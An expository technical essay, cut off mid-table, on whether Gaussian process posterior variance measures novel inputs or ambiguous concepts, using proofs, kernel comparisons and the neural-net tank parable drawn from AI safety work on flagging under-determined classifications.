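# Gaussian process posterior variance: a measure of novel inputs or of ambiguous concepts?

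## Gaussian process regression and the question about its uncertainty

Gaussian process regression is a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited set of measurements. For any new input, it returns a best estimate of the function's value and a variance that indicates how far off the estimate may be. For example, Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the chapter *Regression* of their book on Gaussian processes, used it to predict the torque at one joint of a robot arm from 21 readings of joint position, velocity and acceleration. The squared error was about a seventh of that of a linear fit.

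As long as the method's settings stay fixed, the variance depends on the locations of the measurements but not on their values, which surprises many people at first. For a robot arm, this is mostly convenient. It becomes puzzling when people treat the variance as a general measure of what a model does not know, and in particular as a warning that the data support more than one explanation.

### A distribution over functions

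An input, x, is the thing to be judged, such as a photograph or a list of joint angles. A label, y, is the answer that someone gave for it in the training data. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities before any data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. In simple models the prior covers a few adjustable numbers, such as the slope and intercept of a line, but a Gaussian process is a prior over whole functions. It has a random variable f(x) for each possible input x, representing the function's unknown value there. Any finite set of these variables has a joint Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve with one dimension for each input in the set.

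A bell curve of that kind needs a mean, usually set to zero for convenience, and a covariance for every pair of values. The covariances come from the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that fixes how strongly f(x) and f(x′) vary together under the prior. The kernel therefore contains all the model's assumptions about which inputs are similar. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−½|x − x′|²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth, so the value at one input is good evidence about the values at nearby inputs. Dividing the distance by a length scale changes how close inputs must be for this to hold. Statisticians call the length scale, the noise level and other such settings hyperparameters.

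Measurements are rarely exact, so the usual model adds observation noise: each label equals f(x) plus an independent Gaussian error with variance s².

For the noise-free case Rasmussen and Williams offer a useful picture of what learning then amounts to. Imagine drawing functions from the prior by the million and throwing away every one that misses an observed point. The posterior is the bundle that survives. Nobody has to do this in practice, because Gaussian distributions allow an exact answer. With n training inputs, the posterior for f(x) at a new input x is again Gaussian, with mean m(x) and variance v(x):

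m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here y is the column of the n training labels, K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and kₓ is the column of n kernel values between the new input and each training input. The superscript T transposes kₓ into a row. I is the identity matrix, so s²I adds the noise variance along the diagonal of K. The term k(x, x) is the prior variance at x, before any data, and the second formula subtracts the reduction due to the training inputs. The result, v(x), is the posterior variance of the function itself. The variance of a new noisy measurement is v(x) + s².

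The labels y appear in the first formula but not in the second. Rasmussen and Williams note this in passing, as "a property of the Gaussian distribution". *Gaussian Process Inference*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same observation but adds that practitioners usually fit the hyperparameters to the labels, so the labels do affect the variance indirectly. If the kernel and noise level are held fixed, the labels have no effect on the variance.

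With a single training point, the posterior variance depends on the location of the new input but not on the training label. Under the squared exponential kernel with s² = 0.1, the kernel between the training input and a new input one unit away is about 0.61. If the training label is 2, the formulas give m = 1.10 and v = 0.67. If the label is −2, the mean is −1.10 and the variance is still 0.67. Even a label of 200, which is wildly implausible under a prior with standard deviation 1, would change the mean to 110 and leave v at 0.67. Moving the new input does change v, which is 0.09 at the training point and practically 1, the prior value, three units away.

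In terms of the surviving bundle of functions, the labels decide where the bundle passes but have no influence on how wide it is.

### Uncertainty about what?

Machine learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions whose possible answers are "head" and "tail". The first is how a flipped coin will land, which further study can't make more certain. The second is which of the two the Swahili word "kichwa" means. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would resolve that uncertainty.

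In Gaussian process regression, Hüllermeier and Waegeman treat s² as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and v(x) as the epistemic part, as does Dive into Deep Learning. Dive into Deep Learning also explains that v(x) should grow away from the data because "a greater variety of function values" is consistent with the observations there. This sounds like a statement about rival explanations of the data, but v(x) does not depend on the labels. Either the range of explanations that fit the data never depends on the labels, which would be strange, or "variety" here means something other than having several explanations to choose between.

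Calling the posterior variance "epistemic" doesn't settle whether it measures novelty or ambiguity, because researchers use the word for different things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give a small example in *Position*, a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents. Suppose a model must predict a yes-or-no label for one input, and training has left only two possibilities, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities must call it maximal. Those who define it by the number of remaining possibilities must call it close to zero. Those who define it by distance from the training data can't answer without knowing how much data lay near the input. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, similarly object that density-based, information-based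 and variance-based quantities share one name, and argue that the confusion has led people to design and evaluate methods on shaky foundations. The posterior variance fits both the disagreement and the distance definitions. It is the spread at x of the functions that remain possible after training, and the quantities used to compute it make it a measure of distance from the training inputs.

Two narrower terms distinguish these, and both depend on the idea of a concept. A concept is a rule, such as "is a house cat", that assigns a label to every input.

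Novelty is how poorly the training inputs cover a new input, regardless of labels. Concept ambiguity means that several plausible concepts fit the training data but give the new input different labels. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, describes a classifier that must learn to recognise cats from a training set containing only house cats and dogs. This training set doesn't establish whether wild cats count. Suppose the classifier is then shown a wildcat that looks like a tabby. The picture closely resembles the training pictures, so its novelty is low, but "house cat" and "member of the cat family" fit the training labels equally well and give it different labels. Next, suppose the classifier is shown a dog photographed with a thermal camera. No training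 picture resembles this one, so its novelty is high, but both concepts give it the label "not a cat".

### The tank parable

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an AI safety research agenda from MIRI, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) call the problem of detecting cases like the wildcat "inductive ambiguity identification". The aim is to train systems to detect, and report to their users, cases in which the training data leave the classification of a new input "highly under-determined". The system should ask a person for help only in those cases.

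They introduce it with a parable. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well with little data. The network has actually learned to measure brightness, because every photograph of a Soviet tank was taken on a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank on a cloudy one.

The tank story is only a parable. Taylor and colleagues took it from a 1992 article by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes the original passage, which uses the word "legend" and describes woods with and without hidden tanks, but doesn't mention Soviets. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected decades of retellings in which the weather, the tanks and the army's mistake keep changing. In one of them, the error comes from two rolls of film that were developed differently. Branwen concludes that the event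 probably never happened and that the story likely grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Branwen would rather people stopped telling it, but it still illustrates the logic very well, and the logic doesn't depend on whether the event happened.

Taylor and colleagues want a better classifier to recognise that its training set contains no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and to ask about them. This conflates ambiguous concepts with novel inputs. The definition concerns labels that the data fail to determine, which is ambiguity. But a missing combination of tank and weather is a gap in the inputs, and one could find it without looking at the labels.

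They are more specific about Bayesian methods. A Bayesian classifier keeps a probability distribution over its own parameters. If one of those parameters were a variable L for how relevant light levels are to the answer, the classifier could, without extra machinery, become especially uncertain about exactly those pictures whose classification depends on L. The difficulty, they add, is "having the right variables". In a second approach they describe, a system keeps a list of hypotheses that have done well so far and asks for help whenever these disagree. One hypothesis might be that the user cares about tank type and another that the user cares about brightness; a bright picture of an American tank would then trigger a question. They also allow for a third kind of system, which has no list of hypotheses and works from a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible queries.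 A Gaussian process is such a distribution.

We can represent each picture in the parable as a pair (t, b), where the tank type t is +1 for Soviet and −1 for American, and the brightness b is +1 for sunny and −1 for cloudy. The training pictures are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the test picture is (1, −1), a Soviet tank under cloud. Suppose two people each label the training pictures. The first answers "is this a Soviet tank?", which gives labelling A, and the second answers "does this contain a tank?", which gives labelling B.

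| Picture | Type t | Brightness b | Label under A | Label under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny (training) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| American tank, cloudy (training) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Soviet tank, cloudy (test) | +1 | −1 | withheld | withheld |

Under A, the rules "the label is the tank type" and "the label is the brightness" both fit the two training pictures, but for the test picture the first gives +1 and the second −1. This is the same ambiguity as in the parable. Under B, both rules fail on the American tank, where each predicts −1 but the label is +1, so the ambiguity between type and brightness exists only under A. The obvious rule that fits B is to answer +1 to everything, which gives +1 for the test picture. The rule "+1 if type and brightness match, −1 if they differ" also fits B, but it gives −1 for the test picture. Whether this makes B ambiguous depends on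 whether such a rule is plausible enough to take seriously.

A thousand more sunny Soviet and cloudy American photographs would leave tank type and brightness tied under A, but a single label for (1, −1) would break the tie. Young (2026) proves a similar result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden fair coin fixes the label in one region, while all the training data come from another region, where the labels are unrelated coin flips. No amount of such data gives any information about the hidden coin, but one label from the unvisited region reveals it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how one can collect data. If epistemic uncertainty is defined as what more data would remove, the definition therefore has to allow data from anywhere, including regions not yet sampled.

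The tank example resembles Young's construction except in the role of the training labels. They are worthless in Young's construction, but in the tank example only the labels distinguish a case where a person should be asked about type and brightness from a case where both rules have already been ruled out.

The posterior variance does not depend on those labels. The three pictures are the same under A and B, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, K, kₓ, k(x, x) and s² are also the same, and so is v at the test picture. This raises the question of whether v can detect an ambiguity that exists only under A.

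## Why the labels drop out, and what distance is left

With a fixed kernel and noise level, v is the same under both labellings, so it can't tell them apart. Oddly, this means that someone who has decided where to measure can calculate, before taking any measurements, how uncertain they will be afterwards. A short proof explains why the labels drop out, which the formula for v(x) does not, and shows which assumptions the result needs. Without the labels, v still measures a distance from the training inputs, though usually not the distance to the nearest one.

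### The proof

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the labels. If w stands for the column of n weights (K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ, then m(x) = wᵀy, and the weights depend only on the inputs, the kernel and the noise level. Let r be the residual, the part of f(x) that this weighted sum misses:

r = f(x) − wᵀy

Before any data arrive, f(x) and y are both random. The function's values at the training inputs and at x are jointly Gaussian by the definition of a Gaussian process, and each label adds an independent Gaussian error to one of those values. Sums of this kind are again jointly Gaussian, so f(x) and y are jointly Gaussian, and so are r and y. The covariances between f(x) and the labels are the entries of kₓ, since the errors are independent of f. The covariances among the labels are the entries of K + s²I. It follows that

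cov(r, y) = kₓᵀ − wᵀ(K + s²I) = kₓᵀ − kₓᵀ = 0

No other weights on the labels would predict f(x) better than those in w, so r is uncorrelated with every label. If r were correlated with a label, changing that label's weight would improve the prediction.

Uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, a standard Gaussian variable z is uncorrelated with z², although z determines z² completely. Jointly Gaussian variables are an exception because their means and covariances fix the whole joint distribution. When the covariances between r and y are zero, the joint density splits into a factor for r and a factor for y, so r and y are independent. The labels therefore give no information about r.

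Now write f(x) = wᵀy + r. Once the labels arrive, wᵀy is a known number, while r keeps the distribution it had before. The posterior variance of f(x) is just the variance of r:

v(x) = k(x, x) − 2wᵀkₓ + wᵀ(K + s²I)w = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ

In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version of the argument for noise-free data. They treat random variables as vectors, with uncorrelated variables at right angles. The posterior mean is the perpendicular projection of f(x) onto the space spanned by the training values, and r is the remainder, which is perpendicular to that space.

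The same reasoning applies to all inputs at once. One set of labels leaves a bundle of plausible functions. If the labels change, adding the difference between the new and old posterior means to every function in the bundle gives the bundle for the new labels, with the same relative plausibilities. Adding the same function to every member can shift or bend the bundle, but can't change its width.

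The posterior covariance between function values at two inputs doesn't depend on the labels either. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, point out that any rule for choosing new measurements from variances and covariances alone is therefore also independent of the labels. One such rule picks the measurement with the highest expected information gain, which is the one expected to narrow the posterior most. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats this independence from the labels as a defect and adds a correction that depends on the posterior mean, so that the labels can influence the choice.

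### What the proof assumes

The proof's assumptions decide whether the formula for v(x) returns the correct posterior variance.

One assumption is that nobody used the labels to set the kernel or the noise level; otherwise the labels would affect v through those settings. The noise level can vary from input to input, as it does in Koepernik and Pfaff's *Consistency of Gaussian Process Regression in Metric Spaces* (2021). Their posterior variance still doesn't depend on the labels, because the noise level depends only on where the measurement is taken.

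The noise also has to be Gaussian. Suppose a sensor usually has an error variance of 0.1, but one reading in ten is a glitch whose error has a standard deviation of 100. The prior variance at the measured input is 1. If the reading is 2, it is almost certainly a normal one, and the correct posterior variance there is about 0.12. If the reading is 200, it is certainly a glitch and gives almost no information about f, so the variance stays near 1. Under Gaussian noise, a label of 200 is treated as exactly as informative as a label of 2, which is why it could pull the mean to 110 in the earlier example without affecting v.

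Finally, the formula assumes that nobody chose the inputs by looking at labels they then withheld. Suppose a technician measures f(x) exactly, where its prior is a standard Gaussian, and files the result only if it is positive. If the file has no entry for x, the formula gives the prior variance, 1. But anyone who knows the technician's rule can infer that f(x) is negative, which reduces the variance to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

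Choosing the next input based on labels already in the data set leaves the formula correct, because the choice reveals nothing about f beyond what those labels already reveal. The labels then influence v indirectly, by affecting where later inputs lie. For example, many search procedures measure next where the posterior mean plus some multiple of the standard deviation is highest, and the mean depends on the labels.

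All these conditions assume that the prior describes the function well. Kanagawa and colleagues explain the label-independence, intuitively, as a consequence of assuming a well-specified model. An interval of 1.96 posterior standard deviations either side of the mean should contain the true value 95% of the time, but this is reliable only if the function is a draw from the prior with that kernel. Since real functions are rarely such draws, they advise adapting the kernel to the observed values, for example by maximising the evidence.

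### The same variance for every labelling

A small example shows what the result means for ambiguity. Let there be two training inputs, 0.2 and 0.8, measured without noise, and a test input halfway between them at 0.5. The kernel is squared exponential with length scale 0.3. The kernel value between the test input and each training input is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607, and between the two training inputs it is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. The two weights are equal, at 0.607 / 1.135 ≈ 0.534 each, and

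v(0.5) = 1 − 2 × 0.607² / 1.135 ≈ 0.352

If the labels are −1 and +1, the posterior mean at 0.5 is 0. If both are −1, the mean is about −1.07. This mean goes slightly beyond −1 because the two training values are only weakly correlated under the prior, so they count as nearly separate pieces of evidence that the function is low there. The variance is 0.352 for any pair of labels.

Most people would call the case with labels −1 and +1 undecided, but not the case with two labels of −1. In the first case, the function has to cross zero somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and the data don't show whether it does so before or after 0.5. In the second, it need not cross zero at all. The probability that f(0.5) is positive, computed from the mean and variance, is 50% in the first case and about 4% in the second, a difference due entirely to the mean.

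### A distance between functions

The variance v is usually described as "distance from the data", which is correct if the distance is measured between functions. For each input x, the kernel defines a function k(x, ·) whose value at x′ is the prior covariance between f(x) and f(x′). Under the squared exponential kernel, this function is a bump centred on x. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, form the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The inner product of k(x, ·) and k(x′, ·) in this space is k(x, x′), and it determines lengths and distances as in ordinary geometry.

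The training inputs contribute n functions, and all the weighted sums of those n functions make up their span. The squared distance from k(x, ·) to the sum with weights w₁, …, wₙ is

k(x, x) − 2wᵀkₓ + wᵀKw

Without noise, the weights that minimise this are K⁻¹kₓ, and the minimum is k(x, x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹kₓ, which is v(x). So the posterior variance is the squared distance from the new input's kernel function to the nearest weighted sum of the training inputs' kernel functions. It is zero when some weighted sum equals the new input's kernel function exactly. With noise, we add a term s²wᵀw, which penalises relying heavily on noisy labels, and the minimum is again v(x).

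This distance depends on all the training examples, not just the nearest one, because a weighted sum can draw on all of them. In the example above, the input 0.5 lies 0.3 from each training input. If 0.2 were the only training input, v(0.5) would be 0.632. Adding 0.8 lowers it to 0.352, although the nearest training input is still 0.3 away. The input −0.1 also lies 0.3 from its nearest training input, but both training inputs are on the same side of it, and its variance is 0.627.

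Bånkestad and colleagues study the same effect at the edges of a bounded region. An input near an edge can have training inputs on only one side of it, and in a corner the same is true along every dimension. They drew 10,000 random training sets of 15 points in a square, and the point of highest variance was usually in a corner. They describe the variance there as artificially inflated and tried to correct it with a kernel that reflects the data at the boundary. With 50 training points, this removed 7% of the excess concentration at the boundary in two dimensions and 28% in six. "Artificially" seems a little harsh, because if the prior is right, the value in a corner is harder to predict. But the result means that a high v may reflect the shape of the region as much as any gap in the data.

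We can also interpret v without probability. Each function in the kernel's space has a norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or wigglier. Kanagawa and colleagues show that if we predict f(x) from noise-free values at the training inputs, using the weights K⁻¹kₓ, the largest possible error over all functions with norm at most 1 is √v(x). For any function in the space, the error is at most its norm times √v(x).

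In this bound, the labels' information about the error enters through the norm, not through v. The smallest squared norm of any function that fits the labels is yᵀK⁻¹y. In the two-point example it is 2.31 for the labels −1 and +1, and 1.76 for two labels of −1. Labels that disagree over a short distance require a wigglier function, which may differ more from the prediction.

### Three kernels and their idea of "far"

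The distance comes from the kernel, so the same input can be far from the data under one kernel and close under another. The squared exponential kernel describes functions that are smooth but otherwise unrestricted. The linear kernel, k(x, x′) = xx′ for single numbers, describes straight lines through the origin. The periodic kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)), describes functions that repeat with period p. The table gives the posterior variance under these three common kernels after one noise-free measurement at x = 1, with length scale 1 for the squared exponential kernel and p = 10 for the periodic one.

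| Kernel | v(1.5) | v(6) | v(11) | v(101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |

Only the squared exponential kernel behaves as people expect a novelty detector to, with variance that rises away from the data until it reaches its prior value. Under the linear kernel, one exact measurement fixes the slope of the line and therefore its value everywhere, so even an input a hundred units away is not novel. Under the periodic kernel, the input 101 is ten whole periods from the training input and is equivalent to it, while the closer input 6 is half a period away and almost entirely unknown.

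When inputs have several features, the linear kernel becomes the ordinary dot product, and v is zero wherever the new input is a weighted sum of training inputs. After a single measurement at (1, 0), the variance is zero at (1000, 0) but 0.01 at the nearby point (1, 0.1), because the measurement gave no information about the second feature. Noise changes these values, but the variance still doesn't track ordinary distance. In the one-feature case with s² = 0.1, the variance is about 0.09x², so it grows with the size of the new input and is smallest at the origin, even though no measurement was taken there. Rasmussen and Williams remark in *Regression* that this growth with magnitude is to be expected of a linear model.

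Each of these answers is correct if the function is of the kind the kernel describes. "Novel" here means that the new value is hard to predict from the training values under the prior's assumptions, so an input that looks completely unfamiliar to a person can still be easy to predict. Infinitely wide neural networks also have their own kernels, and therefore their own distances.

### How the variance falls as data accumulate

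For kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs and decrease with it, the link between v and the density of the training inputs is close to what intuition suggests. Adding a training input can never raise the posterior variance anywhere, whatever its label turns out to be. An upper bound on v can therefore ignore all but a few nearby inputs. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, use this to derive a bound from a simple count. If N training inputs lie within a distance ρ of x, then

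v(x) ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + s²/N)

where k(ρ) is the kernel value at distance ρ and k(0) is the prior variance. Take the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1 and s² = 0.1. One training input within half a unit guarantees a variance of at most 0.29, and ten guarantee at most 0.23. However many more arrive within that half unit, the guarantee never drops below 0.22, because the bound treats every one of them as if it were at the full distance. Ten inputs within a tenth of a unit bring it down to 0.02. For the variance at x to vanish, it is enough that ever more inputs fall within an ever smaller radius. They don't need to surround x, and a line of inputs running through it will do.

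Koepernik and Pfaff prove a broader result for any inputs with a defined distance between them, even if the inputs aren't numbers. If the kernel and the noise level vary continuously and measurements keep arriving in every part of the input space, the variance shrinks to zero everywhere in that space.

Lower bounds on v also exist. In *Posterior Covariance Structures in Gaussian Processes*, Cai, Chow and Xi (2024) prove that for noise-free data and a squared exponential kernel, v must be close to its prior value at any input many length scales from all the training inputs. They find that when the length scale is short compared with the gaps between training inputs, the distance to the nearest one is a good guide to v. When the length scale is long, they suggest that the combined distance to all the training inputs matters too, and that this may be why uncertainty is concentrated near the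 edges of the region.

How fast v falls depends on how smooth the kernel is. Kanagawa and colleagues report bounds on v that depend on h, the radius of the largest hole in the training inputs around x. For the Matérn kernels, a family that resembles the squared exponential but allows rougher functions, the bound for noise-free data is a constant times h²ᵃ, where a is the kernel's smoothness. With a = 5/2, a common choice, halving h cuts the bound by a factor of 32. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound falls faster than any power of h as h shrinks.

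Smoother kernels therefore tend to give smaller variances from the same data, but Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this is no reason to prefer them. Using a smoother kernel usually means assuming more about the function, and if the true function is rougher than assumed, the small variance may be wrong. A low v can come from many nearby measurements or from a strong assumption, and v alone isn't enough to determine which.

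What counts as "nearby" in such bounds must also depend on the kernel. *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2023) defines a data density that works for any kernel. For the squared exponential and most Matérn kernels, the training inputs that count towards this density include those in a ball around x. For the linear kernel, the region is shaped like segments of a sphere and contains inputs that point in roughly the same direction as x or the opposite one.

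### Units decide what counts as far

Choosing the squared exponential kernel still leaves the length scale open, and the length scale can matter more than the data. In the two-point example, a length scale of 0.3 gave v(0.5) = 0.352. With the same training inputs, the variance is practically 1 at a length scale of 0.1 and 0.004 at a length scale of 1. Multiplying all the inputs by ten has the same effect as dividing the length scale by ten, so changing units from metres to decimetres can turn a well-covered input into a novel one.

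When inputs have several features, the units of each feature also determine which differences matter. In the tank example, each picture is a pair of tank type and brightness, both coded as ±1. Those numbers were arbitrary, and someone could equally well code tank type as ±0.1 and brightness as ±5. The training pictures are then (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, −5), and the test picture, the Soviet tank under cloud, is (0.1, −5). It lies 0.2 from the American tank under cloud and 10 from the Soviet tank in the sun. With length scale 1 and no noise, its kernel value with the cloudy training picture is exp(−0.02) ≈ 0.98, and with the sunny one it is practically zero. The variance is 1 − 0.98², or about 0.04, and the mean is 0.98 times the cloudy training picture's label.

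The next table compares this coding with the original one and with its mirror image, in which tank type has the large numbers. Labelling A is for the question "Is this a Soviet tank?" and labelling B is for "Does this contain a tank?".

| Coding of type and brightness | v at the test picture | Mean under A | Mean under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type ±1, brightness ±1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Type ±0.1, brightness ±5 | 0.04 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
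| Type ±5, brightness ±0.1 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first row, the variance is almost as high as the prior variance because the combination of a Soviet tank with cloud is far from both training pictures. This looks like a successful warning under A, where the picture is ambiguous, but the variance is just as high under B.

The second row is worse. Under A, the mean is −0.98 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so under the model the chance that f is positive at the test picture is less than one in a million. If the person labelling the pictures cares about tank type, that answer is wrong. It is the same mistake as in the parable, made with great confidence even though the method reports its own uncertainty. In the third row the model is equally confident and happens to be right. Since the labels fit tank type and brightness equally well, the choice between them came from the units.

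A common precaution is to rescale every feature to the same spread before training. Rasmussen and Williams did this with the 21 readings from the robot arm, then used the labels to fit a separate length scale for each reading. Rescaling would turn the second and third rows of the table back into the first. It is a sensible default, but it assumes that a typical difference in one feature matters as much as a typical difference in any other.

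With real photographs, the features are usually pixels. A change in the weather alters nearly all of them, while a change of tank alters only the few that the tank covers. Rescaling each pixel doesn't correct this imbalance. A kernel based on pixel-by-pixel distance would therefore place the cloudy Soviet tank close to the cloudy American one. If its length scale were long enough to make photographs taken in the same weather neighbours, the result would resemble the second row of the table.

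## When disagreement between hypotheses depends on the labels

There is a short argument that posterior variance can't measure ambiguity:

1. With a fixed kernel and noise level, the posterior variance at a new input doesn't depend on the training labels.
2. The labels determine which concepts fit the training data and where those concepts disagree.
3. Therefore, the posterior variance doesn't measure concept ambiguity.

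The argument is valid, since a number that stays the same can't measure something that changes. Premise 1 follows from the proof in the previous section. Premise 2 contains two claims. The first, that the labels determine which concepts fit, is true of any hypothesis class, because a function can't equal both +1 and −1 at the same input. The second, that the labels determine where the surviving concepts disagree, is true of only some hypothesis classes, and the argument depends on it.

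### Linear rules

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes an agent that must find the lowest-cost path through a network. Each edge has three known numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. On its first trip, the agent finds that an edge with the numbers (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and an edge with (1, 0, 0) costs 1.

An edge with (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2. Its numbers are the difference between those of the two observed edges, so any weights that fit the observed costs give it the difference between those costs. An edge with (0, 0, 1) could cost anything, because its numbers are not a weighted sum of the observed edges' numbers.

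If the two observed costs had been 7 and 4 instead, the edge with (0, 1, 1) would cost 3 rather than 2, but its cost would be just as certain. The edge with (0, 0, 1) could still cost anything.

We can see why from the version space, the set of hypotheses in a class that fit all the training data. Here it is a line in the three-dimensional space of weights, because we can add any multiple of (0, 1, −1) to weights that fit without changing the cost of either observed edge. Different observed costs would shift the line but not change its direction, which depends only on the numbers attached to the observed edges.

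The posterior variance leads to the same conclusion. With the linear kernel and no noise, v is 0 at (0, 1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 0, 1), whatever the costs were. For unrestricted linear rules, v is positive exactly where rules in the version space disagree, so novelty and ambiguity coincide and premise 2 is false.

### Functions with a limited norm

The squared exponential kernel has a much richer function space than the linear kernel. For any finite set of training values and any value at a new input, the space contains a function that fits them all. If we allow all these functions, everything outside the training set is undecided. Limiting the norm makes the class more informative, so let the class contain every function in the space with norm at most B, and let the version space contain those that pass exactly through the training values. What values can the functions in the version space take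 at a new input x?

Any function that fits the training data is the sum of the posterior mean m and some function u that is zero at every training input. In the kernel's space, the value of a function at an input equals its inner product with that input's kernel function. Since u is zero at the training inputs, it is perpendicular to their kernel functions, and so to m, which is a weighted sum of them. By Pythagoras, ‖m + u‖² = ‖m‖² + ‖u‖², where ‖m‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y. If the norm of m + u is at most B, the norm of u is at most √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y).

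The value u(x) is the inner product of u with k(x, ·). Only the part of k(x, ·) that is perpendicular to the training inputs' kernel functions contributes, and its length is √v(x), the function-space distance from the previous section. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that limit when u points along the perpendicular part. Scaling u up and down gives every value in between. At x, the functions in the version space therefore fill the interval

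m(x) ± √v(x) · √(B² − yᵀK⁻¹y)

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove that the true function must lie in this interval and note that this result is known, but not widely. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) traces the result to 1959 work by Weinberger and Golomb. The proof by Maddalena and colleagues also shows that requiring a function to take the value z at x raises the smallest possible squared norm by (z − m(x))² / v(x), so the same departure from the mean raises it more where v is smaller.

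In this class, the posterior variance does measure disagreement between hypotheses. The labels affect the width of the interval only through the second square root, which is the same for every x, so they scale the disagreement by the same factor at every input. A system that asked about the input with the widest interval would therefore choose the same input under any labelling.

*Optimal reduced model algorithms for data-based state estimation* (2019) describes such problems geometrically. Linear measurements of an unknown state confine it to a flat slice through the space of all states. The measured values shift the slice without tilting it, and the possible states are the plausible ones in that slice. In the network example, all weights were plausible, so every slice was alike. The functions with norm at most B form a ball, and parallel slices through a ball differ in size but not shape.

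The table shows how the labels affect that size for the two training inputs from the previous section, 0.2 and 0.8, with a length scale of 0.3 and B = 2. The posterior variance at 0.5 is 0.352 in both rows.

| Labels at 0.2 and 0.8 | yᵀK⁻¹y | Possible values at 0.5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | 2.31 | −0.77 to 0.77 | 1.54 |
| −1, −1 | 1.76 | −1.96 to −0.18 | 1.78 |

The interval is narrower for the labels −1 and +1, although most people would call this case undecided. A function that changes sign over a short distance uses more of the permitted norm and has less left for variation elsewhere. With B = 1.5, no function in the class fits those labels. For the same reason, a new label that differs greatly from the prediction narrows the intervals more than an expected one does. This narrowing depends on knowing B in advance, which people rarely do. In an experiment, Maddalena and colleagues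 estimated B from exact values of the function, then added a safety margin. If B grows with the norm of the fitted function, labels that require a wigglier function can widen the intervals instead.

The table also shows that the effect of the labels depends on the kind of answer. If the answer is a number, the labels change only the common factor in the width. If the answer is yes or no, according to the sign of the function, it is undecided at 0.5 with labels of −1 and +1 but decided with two labels of −1. Premise 2 is therefore true for yes-or-no answers, even though the functions and the posterior variance are the same as for numerical answers, because the mean determines whether the interval contains zero.

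The common factor is exact only without noise. Lahr and colleagues assume a limit on the sum of the squared measurement errors. Their best possible bounds have the same form as before, except that the noise level in the formula must be optimised separately for each test input and for the upper and lower bounds. The labels affect the optimal noise level, so they can change the relative widths at different inputs. Suppose B = 2, the prior variance is 1, and we measure the function at one input with an error of at most 0.5. A second input is far enough away that its kernel value with the first is zero. If the label is 0, the function lies between −0.5 and 0.5 at the first input and between −2 and 2 at the second, a range four times as wide. If the label is 2, the ranges are 1.5 to 2 and −1.32 to 1.32, so the second is about 5.3 times as wide.

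The version space in this subsection also differs from the set of functions in a Gaussian process posterior. Kanagawa and colleagues note that when the kernel's function space has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared exponential kernel, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside that space with probability one. Such functions are too rough to have a finite norm. The two sets still share the same v, because both calculations project onto the span of the training data.

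### Threshold rules on a line

If the plausible functions don't form a ball or a whole linear space, parallel slices can differ in much more than size. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each concept is a threshold, with inputs at or above it labeled 1 and those below it labeled 0. All thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. The training inputs are again 0.2 and 0.8, and the new input is 0.5.

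| Labels at 0.2 and 0.8 | Prior probability of these labels | Remaining thresholds | Probability of label 1 at 0.5 | Variance of the label at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
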